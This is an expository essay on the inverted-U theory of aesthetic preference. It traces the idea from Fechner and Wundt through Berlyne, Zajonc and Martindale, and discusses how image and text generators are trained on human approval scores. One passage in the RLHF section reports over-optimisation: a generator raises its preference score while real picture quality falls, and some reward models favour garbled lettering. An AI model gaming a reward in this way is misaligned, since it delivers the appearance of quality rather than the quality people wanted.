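# Novelty, arousal potential and the inverted-U curve of aesthetic preference

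## Background: Wundt's curve and machines trained on approval

According to the inverted-U theory of aesthetic preference, how much people like a picture, song or story depends on how strongly it stimulates them. Too little stimulation bores people, a moderate amount pleases them and too much repels them, so a graph of liking against stimulation looks like an upside-down U. The theory bears on whether a maker's work will settle into a pattern, change without direction or grow more extreme when the audience's approval is the only reward.

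Taken alone, the curve suggests that artists who find its peak will stay there. They may have to move, however, if audiences tire of what they know. The American psychologist Colin Martindale concluded that audiences do tire, and that successive artists must therefore make ever more stimulating work. This idea is hard to test on human artists, because they also work for money, for their teachers and rivals, and for themselves. Generators, the programs that produce images, music or text, are a simpler case because developers adjust many of them to raise a score that stands for human approval.

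### Fechner and Wundt

The German scientist Gustav Fechner published the first major book on the experimental study of taste, *Vorschule der Aesthetik*, in 1876. He wanted an aesthetics "from below", in which researchers collect individual judgements and infer general laws from them, whereas philosophers had started from the laws (*Empirical Aesthetics*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In his best-known experiment, he showed people ten rectangles of equal area, ranging from a square to one with sides in the ratio 2 to 5, and asked which was the most beautiful and which the ugliest. More people chose the golden section, with sides in a ratio of about 1 to 1.618, as the most beautiful than any other shape. Their choices form a single hump when plotted against the rectangles' proportions (beim Graben, 2024, *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal*).

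Later researchers found flaws in Fechner's method and no general preference for the golden section. Fechner himself suspected that people were responding to the shapes' resemblance to books and envelopes, and he reported that a group of manual workers liked the square just as well. He called his procedure the method of choice, and developers of generators still use it to find out what people like, showing them things side by side and asking them to pick.

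Two years before Fechner's book, the physiologist Wilhelm Wundt published a different hump-shaped curve in *Grundzüge der physiologischen Psychologie* (*Principles of Physiological Psychology*, 1874). (Wundt founded an institute for experimental psychology at Leipzig in 1879, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*.) The book was about sensation, and the curve described simple sensations such as a tone, a colour or a taste. On Wundt's account, every sensation has a quality, such as sweetness, and an intensity. Most also have a feeling-tone, somewhere between pleasure and displeasure. The curve shows how the feeling-tone changes as a stronger stimulus makes the sensation more intense.

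Wundt's curve begins at the threshold, the weakest stimulus a person can feel, where pleasure is almost zero. Pleasure rises to a maximum at a moderate strength, then falls to zero at a point of indifference. Beyond that point the person feels displeasure, which grows until the stimulus reaches the limit of what the sense can register.

Wundt reached this shape more by argument than by measurement, starting from pain. Very strong sensations hurt, and they hurt more as they grow stronger. As a sensation weakens, the displeasure must at some point fall to zero, and Wundt expected to find pleasure below that point. Everyday experience seemed to support this, since people enjoy light tickling and moderate exercise, and a pure tone that is pleasant at first becomes painful as it gets louder. Pleasure must also fall to zero near the threshold of sensation, because the sensation itself disappears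 there.

That argument fixes the two ends of the curve but not its peak, which Wundt thought probably lies where sensation grows in simple proportion to the stimulus. Weaker sensations, he reasoned, are too faint to give much pleasure. He thought pleasure depended on feeling changes, and at greater strengths people can no longer feel small ones. He compared this with money. One extra thaler means as much to the owner of 100 thalers as ten mean to the owner of 1,000, so a very rich person hardly notices ordinary gains. A very poor person has too little to enjoy, so a moderate fortune gives the best conditions for happiness.

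Wundt also thought that different sensations peak at different strengths. Bitterness is already unpleasant at intensities where sweetness is close to its best, and some substances that stink when concentrated make good perfumes when diluted. Later taste experiments partly support his curve. Salty and sour solutions become more pleasant and then less pleasant as they get stronger. Sweet solutions mostly become more pleasant up to a maximum and then decline very little, while bitter ones mostly become less pleasant. Babies one to three days old reject sour and bitter solutions and accept sugar. Even for simple sensations, then, the inverted U is common but has clear exceptions, and pleasantness depends on the kind of taste as well as its strength.

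In the third edition of the *Grundzüge* (1887), Wundt remarked that the feeling that accompanies a sensation weakens as the sensation lasts. He inferred that the peak and the point of indifference must shift continually, even in a person whose senses stay as keen as before. On this view, the curve describes a person's response only at one moment. For makers and audiences, this shifting matters more than the exact place of the peak.

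Wundt's horizontal axis showed the intensity of a stimulus. In 1970, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne named the "Wundt curve" and, as beim Graben recounts, replaced intensity with "arousal potential", the power of a stimulus to raise a person's level of bodily and mental activation. This change brought novelty and complexity into the curve. It also meant that the curve needed new evidence before anyone could apply it to art, because the fact that a deafening tone hurts doesn't show that people dislike intricate music.

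### A song heard many times

When a listener first hears a song on the radio, the song is novel, and an unexpected chord may raise the listener's arousal, sharpening attention and slightly quickening the pulse. Novelty depends on what the listener has heard before, so the same recording can be new to one person and familiar to another. Complexity depends more on the song itself: how many different parts it has, and how hard it is to guess one part from the others. By the fortieth hearing, the listener knows the whole song, and the chord has little effect. Psychologists call this weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus habituation.

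Each hearing of a song lowers its arousal potential a little, moving it left along the inverted U. A catchy jingle that starts at the peak moves down towards indifference. A dense, difficult piece may start far to the right, where it is unpleasant. Repetition first moves it up to the peak, so the listener comes to enjoy it before it too becomes dull. If the theory is right, repetition should quickly spoil simple songs but improve complicated ones for a while.

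Information theory makes some of this exact by measuring surprise in bits. If a listener gives an event probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. A chord the listener gave a 50% chance carries 1 bit, and a chord given one chance in 64 carries 6. The average surprise over everything that might come next is the entropy, a common measure of how unpredictable a piece is. With repetition, the listener learns to expect the chord that comes, so p rises and the surprise falls.

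Some theorists have built an inverted U from these quantities. They multiply an event's surprise, which stands for its novelty, by its probability, which stands for how far it confirms what the listener expected. The product, −p log₂ p, is zero for a certain event and approaches zero as an event becomes impossible. Beim Graben puts its maximum at a probability of about 0.37. The formula shows how two opposed tendencies can produce a hump, but it is a weak explanation because the hump follows from the decision to multiply, and because the product never drops below zero and so cannot represent the displeasure in Wundt's curve.

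If the whole audience tires of the song, its writer has to change something, but the change need not be towards more stimulation. Drift is any sustained change over time in what makers produce, and escalation is drift towards higher arousal potential. Popular music drifts without escalating if songwriters abandon guitars for synthesizers and go back to guitars ten years later. It escalates when each year's songs are louder, denser and harder to predict than the last year's.

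Habituation alone gives a reason to expect styles to drift. A bored audience wants something different, and after a decade of noisy music a quiet ballad is different. Expecting escalation requires a further premise, such as that makers run out of ways to be new at the same level of stimulation. Evidence that styles keep changing therefore does little to support Martindale's claim that they change toward more stimulation.

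### Training a generator on approval

Developers first train a text generator to imitate human writing, or an image generator to imitate captioned pictures. Imitation reproduces mediocre work along with good work, so they usually add another training stage. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey of the field, traces the method to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 used people's choices between pairs of behaviours to train programs that played Atari games and controlled robots.

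Training on approval starts with a large set of comparisons. In each, a person sees two outputs for the same request, or prompt, and picks the better one. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a recent example in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. It comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard on which users vote between the outputs of competing models. After discarding careless voters and poor prompts, they had about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 generators.

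Training can take an enormous number of outputs, far more than people could judge one by one. Engineers therefore use the votes to train a second program, the reward model, to stand in for the voters. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers with choices:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

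Two outputs with equal scores should split the vote evenly. With a lead of one point, about 73 per cent of people should choose the higher-scoring output, and with a lead of two points, about 88 per cent. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability it assigns to people's actual choices. In the notation of *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), training minimises the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ is the S-shaped function in the formula above. A confident wrong prediction adds far more to this average than a hesitant one.

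Developers can also divide approval into parts. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an image generator from Alibaba, lists separate reward models for how well a picture matches its prompt, for portraits and for aesthetic quality. The aesthetic model scores balanced composition, realistic lighting, texture fidelity and overall coherence. Systems like this turn "being liked" into a number that a computer can calculate for any picture.

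In the last stage the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Each change is small. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes improvement by steps that never go far from the version of the model that produced the scored responses. Many small steps can still add up to a long journey, and so developers also tie the generator to its starting point. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on these methods, gives the aim in a line: maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the generator as it stood before this stage. As a formula, training maximises

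average reward − β × KL(new generator ‖ reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one, averaged over the new generator's outputs. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

In the exact solution of this problem, the ideal generator multiplies the old probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two poems were equally probable at the start and their scores differ by one point, the better-scoring poem becomes 2.7 times as probable as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as probable when β is 0.1. A strong penalty thus preserves much of the original variety, most of which can be lost to small differences in score when the penalty is weak.

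A strong penalty slows learning because it holds the generator close to a reference model that usually doesn't score very well on the reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, adds that the usual penalty discourages exploration, including the discovery of new kinds of picture that would score well. It proposes applying the penalty selectively, based on how uncertain the reward is.

Developers accept a penalty because the reward model only approximates people's preferences. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term over-optimisation for cases where a generator learns too much from one reward and gets worse outside its training conditions. When Ban and colleagues trained an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on a preference score alone, the score kept climbing while the real quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then fell. Some reward models encouraged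 garbled lettering that no one had asked for. The team added automatic checks on whether each picture contained what the prompt requested, and cancelled the preference reward whenever a known fault appeared. The resulting generator scored 69 points above the original on Arena's leaderboard, which means winning about 60 of every 100 votes between the two under the usual formula for such ratings.

When a model is trained on a flawed score from a reward model, the real quality of its output also rises and then falls. A graph of this is easy to mistake for Wundt's curve, but its horizontal axis is the amount of training, and the decline comes from errors in the reward model. Quality would decline even if people's liking for stimulation had no peak.

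Developers can collect new votes on the improved generator's output and retrain the reward model, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* explains, and then repeat the cycle. Between updates, the reward model gives a picture the same score the thousandth time as the first, whereas a person who had seen it a thousand times might well have tired of it.

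## Berlyne's theory of arousal and liking, 1960 to 1976

Daniel Berlyne came to art through the study of curiosity. Born in England in 1924, he wrote a doctoral thesis on human curiosity at Yale and taught at the University of Toronto from 1962 until his death in 1976. He left a last book unfinished, and the journal *Motivation and Emotion* printed the surviving chapters. Berlyne wanted to know why animals and people spend so much time looking at, listening to and sniffing things that will neither feed nor harm them. Pictures and music are examples of such things, so a theory of why a rat inspects a strange object might also partly explain why people look at pictures and listen to music.

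The leading theory in the psychology Berlyne learned at Yale was drive reduction. It held that needs such as hunger, thirst and pain put an animal into an uncomfortable state, called a drive, and that whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. On this view, a well-fed, safe animal should do nothing. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish translation of his 1966 article in *Science*, collected facts that didn't fit. A hungry rat may explore something new before it settles down to eat, and a bird may risk its life to approach a strange object. He added that anyone who has had to manage a child with nothing to do must doubt that living things want as little stimulation as possible.

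### The sources of arousal potential

Berlyne traced arousal potential, the power of a stimulus to raise arousal, to three groups of properties.

Psychophysical properties depend closely on physical quantities, such as the brightness of a light, the colour of a surface or the loudness of a sound. Wundt's original curve described these properties. Ecological properties come from a stimulus's connection with things that help or harm the body, as with the smell of bread or a picture of a snake.

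Berlyne himself added what he called the collative properties, which a person can detect only by collating, or comparing, one thing with another. The things compared may be present together, as when a viewer finds a pattern complex because its parts differ from one another. They may also be separated in time, as when a listener finds a tune novel after hearing nothing like it before, or a chord surprising after expecting a different one. Berlyne's list also included incongruity, variability and how puzzling a stimulus is.

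Berlyne thought each group of properties corresponded to one of the unifying ideas of modern science: psychophysical properties to energy, ecological properties to natural selection, and collative properties to information theory, which was then new. Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂ p bits, which gave him a way to compare a picture with a melody, though only under certain assumptions. An experimenter can calculate how unpredictable a computer-generated pattern is from the way it was generated, but a viewer's uncertainty depends on what the viewer has noticed and remembers.

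Most of the early evidence came from measuring where people look. In one experiment Berlyne showed adults pairs of animal drawings side by side, ten times for ten seconds each. The drawing on one side stayed the same while the other changed every time. As the trials went on, people spent less time looking at the repeated drawing and more looking at the new ones. In other experiments people looked longer at the more complex or irregular of two simple figures. With more elaborate figures, looking time peaked and then fell as the complexity became extreme, and the level of complexity at which it peaked varied greatly from person to person.

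The preferred level of complexity also changes with age. Newborns looked longer at a 2-by-2 checkerboard than at 4-by-4 or 12-by-12 boards. Eight-week-olds preferred a moderately complex board, and twenty-week-olds preferred a 24-by-24 board. Sharper eyesight doesn't explain the change, because eight-week-olds can already tell the finest board from plain grey. Since the preferred level depends on the viewer, no single number can measure how close a picture is to the peak for everyone.

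Berlyne concluded that collative properties, such as complexity and novelty, outweigh the others in controlling this kind of exploration. The experiments support a narrower claim, that collative properties have the most influence when loudness, food and danger are absent. The drawings were neutral, quiet and harmless, and the viewers had no particular reason to attend to any of them.

In the theory of art that Berlyne published in 1971, *Aesthetics and Psychobiology*, the three sources add up:

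total arousal potential = psychophysical + ecological + collative

In Berlyne's theory, liking depends on the total arousal potential from all sources. A quiet but intricate string quartet and a loud but repetitive dance track could have the same total and please a listener equally. Calculating the total requires a common unit for decibels of loudness and bits of surprise, which Berlyne did not have. Experimenters could instead vary one source, hold the others steady, and check whether liking changed in the direction a sum would imply.

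### From relief to reward

In his first theory of why stimulation pleases people, set out in *Conflict, arousal, and curiosity* (1960), Berlyne tried to preserve the idea of drive reduction. He acknowledged in the book's summary that, when he began planning it, he would have been surprised to end up with "a highly modified form of drive-reduction theory". In this version, high arousal replaced hunger as the uncomfortable state, and whatever lowered arousal was rewarding. Curiosity fits this scheme well. A puzzling object leaves a person uncertain, the uncertainty raises arousal, and a closer look brings relief.

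People also seek out excitement, which is harder to explain as relief. Berlyne argued that boredom is itself a state of high arousal, since bored people are restless, so a moderately interesting stimulus calms them. On this account, people like moderate arousal potential best because it produces the lowest arousal. He also described an "arousal jag", a brief rise in arousal that people accept for the sake of the drop that follows, as on a roller coaster or just before the punch line of a joke.

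The 1966 article reported a direct test of the idea that resolving uncertainty is rewarding. Berlyne and his colleagues showed people a blurred picture, and pressing a key replaced it with either a sharp version of the same picture or a different sharp picture. Preliminary results suggested that people pressed more readily when the key revealed the sharp version of the blurred picture. Since both replacements were sharp, a taste for clear pictures can't explain the difference. The reward was greatest when the first picture was moderately blurred. Berlyne suggested that at that level people begin to name what they see but can't yet recognise it, so many rival guesses are possible.

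In the same article, Berlyne described behaviour that relief explains less well. He called the search for a particular missing piece of information specific exploration, but in diversive exploration an animal or person looks for stimulation from any source and with any content, provided it offers about the right amount of novelty, surprise or variety. Someone who switches on the radio to fill a dull evening, for example, is not looking for particular information. Berlyne noted evidence that long periods in monotonous surroundings impair various mental functions, and argued that overly demanding surroundings also make the nervous system less efficient.

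By 1971 Berlyne had accepted that a moderate rise in arousal can be rewarding in itself. Physiologists had found that rats will press a lever to send a weak electric current into some parts of their own brains, and will work to stop a current in others. He took this as evidence for separate systems of reward and aversion. As arousal potential increases, the reward system responds first. The aversion system has a higher threshold, so mild stimuli barely affect it, but at full strength it outweighs the reward system. Berlyne still thought relief was pleasurable, and explained it by adding a secondary reward system, which produces pleasure by damping the aversion system when arousal falls.

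Each system's response follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelling off. Hedonic value, Berlyne's term for how rewarding or pleasant a stimulus is, equals the reward curve minus the aversion curve. With the standard S-shaped function of statistics, the logistic function, the difference is

H(a) = R / (1 + exp(−(a − r))) − P / (1 + exp(−(a − p)))

Here a is arousal potential and H(a) is hedonic value. R and P are the full strengths of the reward and aversion systems. The reward system reaches half its full strength at a = r, and the aversion system does so at a = p. These two values represent the systems' thresholds.

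As an illustration, let R = 1, P = 1.6, r = 3 and p = 7. These numbers are invented.

| Arousal potential | Reward | Aversion | Hedonic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 4.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 7.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.41 | −0.41 |

Liking peaks near 0.70 when arousal potential is about 4.7, and turns negative near 7.5. At the peak, the reward system's response is still growing, but the aversion system's response is growing just as fast. Past the peak, each extra unit of arousal potential adds more displeasure than pleasure.

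The gap between the thresholds produces the hump. If both systems had the same threshold, the formula would reduce to a single S-curve multiplied by R − P, and liking would only rise or only fall. The greater strength of the aversion system produces the displeasure at the far end. If the two systems were equally strong, the peak would lie at 5, midway between the thresholds, and liking would then fall back towards zero but not below it.

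The formula also fits both experiences that Berlyne wanted to explain. A bored person whose stimulation rises from 1 to 4 gains pleasure, because H rises from 0.12 to 0.66. An overwhelmed person whose stimulation drops from 9 to 5 gains even more, because H rises from −0.41 to 0.69. In 1960 Berlyne had explained all reward as relief, but in this formula relief occurs only on the right-hand side of the curve.

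Because the theory is this flexible, it doesn't predict where the peak lies. Wundt's argument had fixed the two ends of his curve, but the middle was conjecture, and Berlyne's brain systems don't determine the peak's location either. Nobody could measure r and p directly in the brain, so researchers had to find the peak by asking people what they liked.

### Interesting and pleasing

Berlyne reported in 1963 that people rated complex patterns as more interesting than simple ones but less pleasing, so their answers depended on the question asked. Similarly, they looked longer at complex patterns when the patterns were new, but after several seconds with both a complex pattern and a simple one, they tended to choose the simple one for a second look. Berlyne explained this by the two kinds of exploration. A person who hasn't yet taken in a complex pattern needs information from it, and once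 that need is met, the choice depends more on pleasure.

Wohlwill (1968), in *Amount of stimulus exploration and preference as differential functions of stimulus complexity*, compared seven levels of complexity, since two or three can't reveal the shape of a curve. Judges rated photographs of landscapes and towns, and slides of modern paintings, for variation in colour, shape, texture and line direction. Twenty-eight students then saw each slide in half-second flashes and could ask for as many as they wanted. Afterwards they saw the slides again without a time limit and rated how much they liked each one, from 1 to 7.

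The number of flashes rose steadily with complexity. For the photographs, it went from about 5 at the simplest level to between 7 and 8 at the most complex. Liking rose and then fell, and a statistical test confirmed the bend in the curve. Interest therefore kept rising after liking began to fall, as Berlyne's distinction between them implied. An artist who wants people to keep looking has reason to make more complex work than one who wants to please them.

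The evidence for the hump looks weaker slide by slide. Average liking for the paintings rose up to the sixth of the seven complexity levels, and the fall at the seventh depends on one picture, Léger's *New York*. Among the photographs, a lake scene scored 6.0 and a bridge over the Potomac 3.9, although the judges had rated them equally complex. Berlyne could attribute that gap to ecological properties, since water and greenery matter to living things in ways that a bridge doesn't. But the gap is larger than the whole rise and fall that complexity produced in liking for the paintings.

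Wohlwill cites stronger support from studies with artificial material. In 1966, Vitz composed random patterns and tone sequences with known amounts of information, and people liked those with intermediate amounts best. The preferred amount differed a good deal between individuals, was related to musical training for the tones, and shifted as people heard or saw more of the material.

Berlyne's term "hedonic value" covers several kinds of response, which makes experiments harder to compare. *Berlyne Revisited* (Marin, Lampatz and colleagues, 2016) lists pleasure, preference and utility, which researchers measure by ratings, and reward value and incentive value, which they infer from behaviour. In 1974 Berlyne introduced "hedonic tone" for the verbal reports alone and warned that the various measures might not share the same physiological basis.

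Berlyne's laboratory guarded against the problem by using many rating scales. Some described the work (simple or complex), some evaluated it (ugly or beautiful), and others recorded the viewer's own state, such as tension. Statistical analysis showed that the answers largely reduced to two or three dimensions, including hedonic tone, arousal and complexity. Later researchers used this result to justify using a single scale and, as Marin and colleagues complain, often didn't explain their choice. In Marin and colleagues' own experiment with music, listeners liked the more complex excerpts better but found them less pleasant.

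### How familiarity can raise liking

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the social psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that repeated exposure to a thing, with no reward attached, makes people like it more. This is now known as the mere exposure effect. His results seemed to contradict any theory in which people enjoy novelty.

In Zajonc's first experiment, 72 people learned to pronounce made-up "Turkish" words. Each word appeared on a card for about two seconds, and different words appeared once, twice, 5, 10 or 25 times in a mixed sequence of 86 trials. Zajonc then told the participants that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess how good each word's meaning was on a scale from 0 to 6, including two words they had never seen. Unseen words averaged 2.56, a little below the neutral point of 3, and words seen 25 times averaged 3.61. Every word appeared at every frequency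 across participants, so a pleasant-sounding word couldn't produce this difference by itself.

Practice at pronouncing the words might have made them seem better, so Zajonc repeated the procedure with imitation Chinese characters that people only had to look at. Ratings rose from 2.67 with no exposure to 3.78 after 25 exposures. When people rated how much they might like men shown in yearbook photographs, ratings rose from 2.79 to 3.61. In each case liking increased roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two had about the same effect as going from five to ten. This would explain why a few more encounters with an ordinary English word do not change its rating.

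Zajonc denied that curiosity shows liking. He argued that an animal turns towards a strange object because the object might be dangerous, while familiar objects do not need checking. He cited work by Harrison, who measured how much one group of people explored a set of stimuli and how much another group liked them. The two measures were negatively correlated, at −0.69 for nonsense words, −0.69 for characters and −0.60 for faces. These figures fit Berlyne's separation of interest from pleasure, although Berlyne and Zajonc disagreed about how novelty affects pleasure.

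The curve can reconcile the two if repetition lowers arousal potential, as it does for a song heard many times. On this reading, Zajonc's unfamiliar words and faces began to the right of the peak, where they were too novel to be comfortable, and people liked them more as repetition moved them left towards the peak.

Zajonc himself supplied some of the evidence for the leftward movement. He projected the "Turkish" words for 15 people while measuring their skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal (the apparatus failed for one person). The response to a word shrank with repetition and settled at a low level after seven or eight showings. A word that appeared only once, on the 67th trial, still produced a large response, so the decline wasn't simply because people were growing tired of the session.

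The same data pose a problem for Berlyne's theory. The skin response stopped falling after seven or eight showings, but liking keeps rising between the tenth and the twenty-fifth if it follows the logarithm of exposure. If lower arousal were the whole cause of greater liking, liking should stop rising when the skin response stops falling. Zajonc proposed that a new thing provokes caution and a conflict between possible responses, and that both fade when nothing bad happens. This predicts a rise in liking but gives no reason for a later fall, and Zajonc left open whether liking declines after many more repetitions.

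Older studies of music that Zajonc reviewed suggest that repetition can increase liking. In 1924 Moore and Gilliland played records to students once a week for 25 weeks. The students came to like the classical records more, but their liking for the jazz did not change. In 1953 Alpert played people sounds with unfamiliar rhythms. The listeners found the sounds unpleasant at first, came to like them with repetition, and then grew indifferent, moving along the whole curve from right to left. Zajonc warned that many of the early studies were loosely run, with teachers testing their own classes and students calling out their opinions.

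In "Novelty, complexity, and hedonic value" (1970), Berlyne reported that as people saw patterns repeatedly, they came to like simple ones less and complex ones more. Neither a general rule that familiarity increases liking nor one that it causes boredom can explain both results.

The invented numbers used earlier show how the curve produces this result. A simple pattern with an arousal potential of 3.1 and a complex one at 6.1 have the same hedonic value, 0.49, because they lie at equal heights on opposite sides of the peak. If repetition lowers the arousal potential of each by one unit, the simple pattern's hedonic value falls to 0.28 and the complex pattern's rises to 0.68. If the complex pattern then loses two more units, its arousal potential is 3.1 and its hedonic value returns to 0.49.

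Berlyne's results are better evidence for the theory than Zajonc's because he separated simple patterns from complex ones and so had a prediction for each. If a researcher decides where on the curve a stimulus started only after seeing how its ratings changed, the curve can fit a rise, a fall, or a rise followed by a fall. It would still be hard to explain with the curve why liking fell and then recovered while the stimulus kept losing novelty, or why simple patterns gained more liking from repetition than complex ones.

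A rise and then a fall in liking, such as Alpert observed, may instead result from two separate processes, in which people grow comfortable with a thing and, more slowly, grow tired of it. Together these can produce the same pattern over time without any fixed curve linking pleasure to arousal. Liking for complex patterns would rise for longer because they take longer to learn. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change arousal without changing familiarity, for instance by adding noise or altering brightness.

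### What the theory predicts

Martindale and his colleagues later drew out the theory's main predictions to test them. The most familiar is that liking should rise and then fall as arousal potential increases, forming an inverted U. Testing this requires stimuli on both sides of the peak, because an experimenter who uses a narrow range might see only the rising or falling half of the curve. This could explain Berlyne's 1963 finding that pleasingness declined with complexity, if all the patterns lay to the right of the peak. A straight line is therefore weak evidence against the theory unless the range was wide. An upright U, with the least liking in the middle, would be strong evidence against it.

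Berlyne's theory makes a more distinctive prediction because it adds up the arousal potential from all sources. If liking peaks at a total of 4.7 units and a picture's colours contribute 1, the best amount from everything else is 3.7. If brighter colours contribute 3, that amount drops to 1.7. People should therefore prefer simpler designs in bright colours than in dull ones, and simpler music when it is loud. A theory in which people have separate favourite levels of complexity and brightness predicts no such trade-off, so this test can distinguish the two theories even if both predict an inverted U for each property alone.

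Arousal from other sources should also affect liking. Suppose that in a quiet room an intricate piece of music has an arousal potential of 4.7 and a plain one 2.7. On the illustrative curve their hedonic values are 0.70 and 0.40, so the listener prefers the intricate piece. Traffic noise that adds 2 units to both would reverse the preference, lowering the intricate piece to 0.29 and raising the plain one to 0.70. Anger, exercise or strong coffee should have the same effect if arousal from all sources adds to a single total. A listener might also turn to plainer music simply because the noise is distracting, so a shift in taste wouldn't prove that arousal combines this way.

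Berlyne's last claim was that the collative properties of novelty, complexity and surprise should predict preferences better than intensity or meaning does. The result of any test of this claim depends partly on which stimuli the experimenter chooses. Black-and-white polygons vary in complexity and little else, so complexity will look important. Real works of art are a harder test because they also differ in colour, subject and associations, as Wohlwill's lake and bridge did. Experiments from the 1980s onwards went against several of Berlyne's predictions. Some of these experiments were by Martindale, who had already built his account of artistic change on Berlyne's theory.

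## Martindale's theory of escalation in the arts, 1973 to 1990

Berlyne's theory describes what one person likes at one moment. Martindale, who worked at the University of Maine, turned it into a theory of art history. He published a laboratory simulation of literary change in 1973 and a book on the psychology of literary history in 1975, and explained the theory most fully in *The Clockwork Muse* (1990). He claimed that art must grow ever more stimulating, and that its dreamlike content rises and falls in cycles as this happens.

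In *Aesthetic Evolution*, Martindale (1986) introduced the problem by comparing a Bach fugue with John Cage's silent piece *4′33″*. The two works have almost nothing in common except that people call both music. Yet a long series of small steps leads from one to the other, and Martindale thought psychology could explain why the steps went in that direction.

### From habituation to escalation

Martindale modelled his theory on Darwin's. Any evolving system needs a supply of variants, a criterion that favours the same variants over a long time, and a way to preserve the variants selected. In the arts, books, scores and museums preserve them. Variants appear partly because people copy imperfectly, but mostly because artists don't want to copy.

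The nineteenth-century critic Hippolyte Taine proposed that works survive if they suit the "moral temperature" of their time. Martindale objected that this temperature keeps changing. Pornography does badly in a puritanical society and moralising fiction does badly in a licentious one, so neither gains ground in the long run. He thought pleasure was a steadier criterion for survival, and compared it to Darwin's sexual selection, in which male birds evolved brilliant plumage because females preferred it over many generations.

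Martindale argued that people choose works of medium arousal potential, as Berlyne held, but that repetition lowers that potential, both in a work and in others like it. An artist who imitates a successful predecessor therefore stimulates the audience less than the predecessor did, and has to put more arousal potential into the work to give the same pleasure. The next artist has to raise it again, because the audience is already used to the stronger work.

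In principle, the increase could come from any of Berlyne's three sources of arousal potential, but intensity soon reaches a limit. Music can only get so loud and a canvas so big, and a poet has almost no intensity to adjust. Some artists do increase intensity. *The evolution of style and gigantism in new media art* (Galanter, 2011) describes artists competing for attention through spectacle, with projections as big as a wall.

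Meaning has limits too. People differ in what matters to them, so a poet can't be sure that a subject he cares about will move readers. And in a religious age, when every painter already paints the Crucifixion, no weightier subject is left. Collative properties, such as novelty and incongruity, have no obvious limit, because an artist can always depart a little further from what came before. Cage's piece has no loudness and no intricate melody, so any arousal it caused in a concert hall must have come largely from surprise. Martindale therefore expected the long-run increase to appear mainly in collative properties. He thought that peak shift, a tendency to respond most strongly to slightly exaggerated versions of what one already likes, would keep the change gradual.

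Scholars in the humanities complained that Martindale's theory reduced the history of art to a meaningless quest for novelty. Martindale replied that artists want many other things, but that these aims vary unsystematically, whereas the pressure for novelty always acts in the same direction. He argued that only this pressure can produce a lasting trend, even if novelty matters little to any particular artist.

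This reply depends on how strong the pressure for novelty is. Suppose it adds half a unit of arousal potential in each generation, while everything else adds a random shock of about one unit, up or down. After 25 generations the pressure has added 12.5 units and the shocks typically add up to about 5, so the trend is clear. If the pressure adds only a tenth of a unit per generation, its total is 2.5 and the shocks can easily hide it. A weak constant pressure eventually outweighs the shocks, but perhaps only after more generations than most artistic traditions last. The reply also assumes that no other constant pressure acts in the opposite direction.

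### Göller and the Russian formalists

Adolf Göller, a professor of architecture in Stuttgart, traced changes of style to boredom before Martindale did. In a lecture published in 1887, he asked why architectural styles never stop changing. His answer, as the art historian John Onians explains in *Göller*, rested on "memory images". Someone who repeatedly sees a type of façade gradually forms a mental image of it, and enjoys forming it. Once the image is complete, the pleasure fades. Göller called this jading, or form-fatigue, and thought it affected even the finest forms. Greek builders came to find their Doric columns too thick, and the façades of the High Renaissance came to look too flat.

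Göller limited this law to forms that have no meaning. He thought paintings, sculptures and even cathedrals escape jading because they prompt reflection and deep feeling. Martindale applied habituation to all the arts, though he agreed that people tire of meaningful things more slowly.

Onians also reports three ways Göller thought architects could avoid jading. They could arrange familiar elements in new compositions, combine them differently, or intensify them with longer proportions, richer ornament and deeper shadows. Only intensification is escalation, so on Göller's account a jaded public makes architects change their buildings but doesn't force them to escalate. He expected intensification mainly from young designers, whose memory images were less complete, and thought older ones would more often recombine familiar elements.

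The art historian Heinrich Wölfflin attacked Göller's theory soon after it appeared, arguing that fatigue explains why styles change but not what they change into. Later critics repeated this objection. Wölfflin nevertheless had a similar idea of his own. *Boredom and space* (2015) compares Göller's jading with the "blunting" that Wölfflin described in 1888, in which architectural forms lose their power to impress.

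The Russian formalists, a group of literary scholars active in the 1910s and 1920s, reached a similar theory by studying literature. Their best-known member, Viktor Shklovsky, held that habit deadens perception, so that people stop noticing even their houses and clothes. He thought art restores the sensation by making things strange and difficult to take in. Steiner shows in *The three metaphors* that by 1919 Shklovsky had extended this idea to art itself, arguing that readers also grow used to literary forms and that a new form appears in order to replace one that has lost its effect.

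In a booklet of 1921, Shklovsky described coexisting schools of writing, one dominant and the others obscure. When the dominant school wears out, a younger one rises to take its place, but the defeated school survives in obscurity and can rise again. He did not conclude that literature must grow steadily stranger. In an introduction to the essays of Yuri Tynianov, another formalist, Daria Khitrova likewise stresses that the formalists did not see literary history as a straight line.

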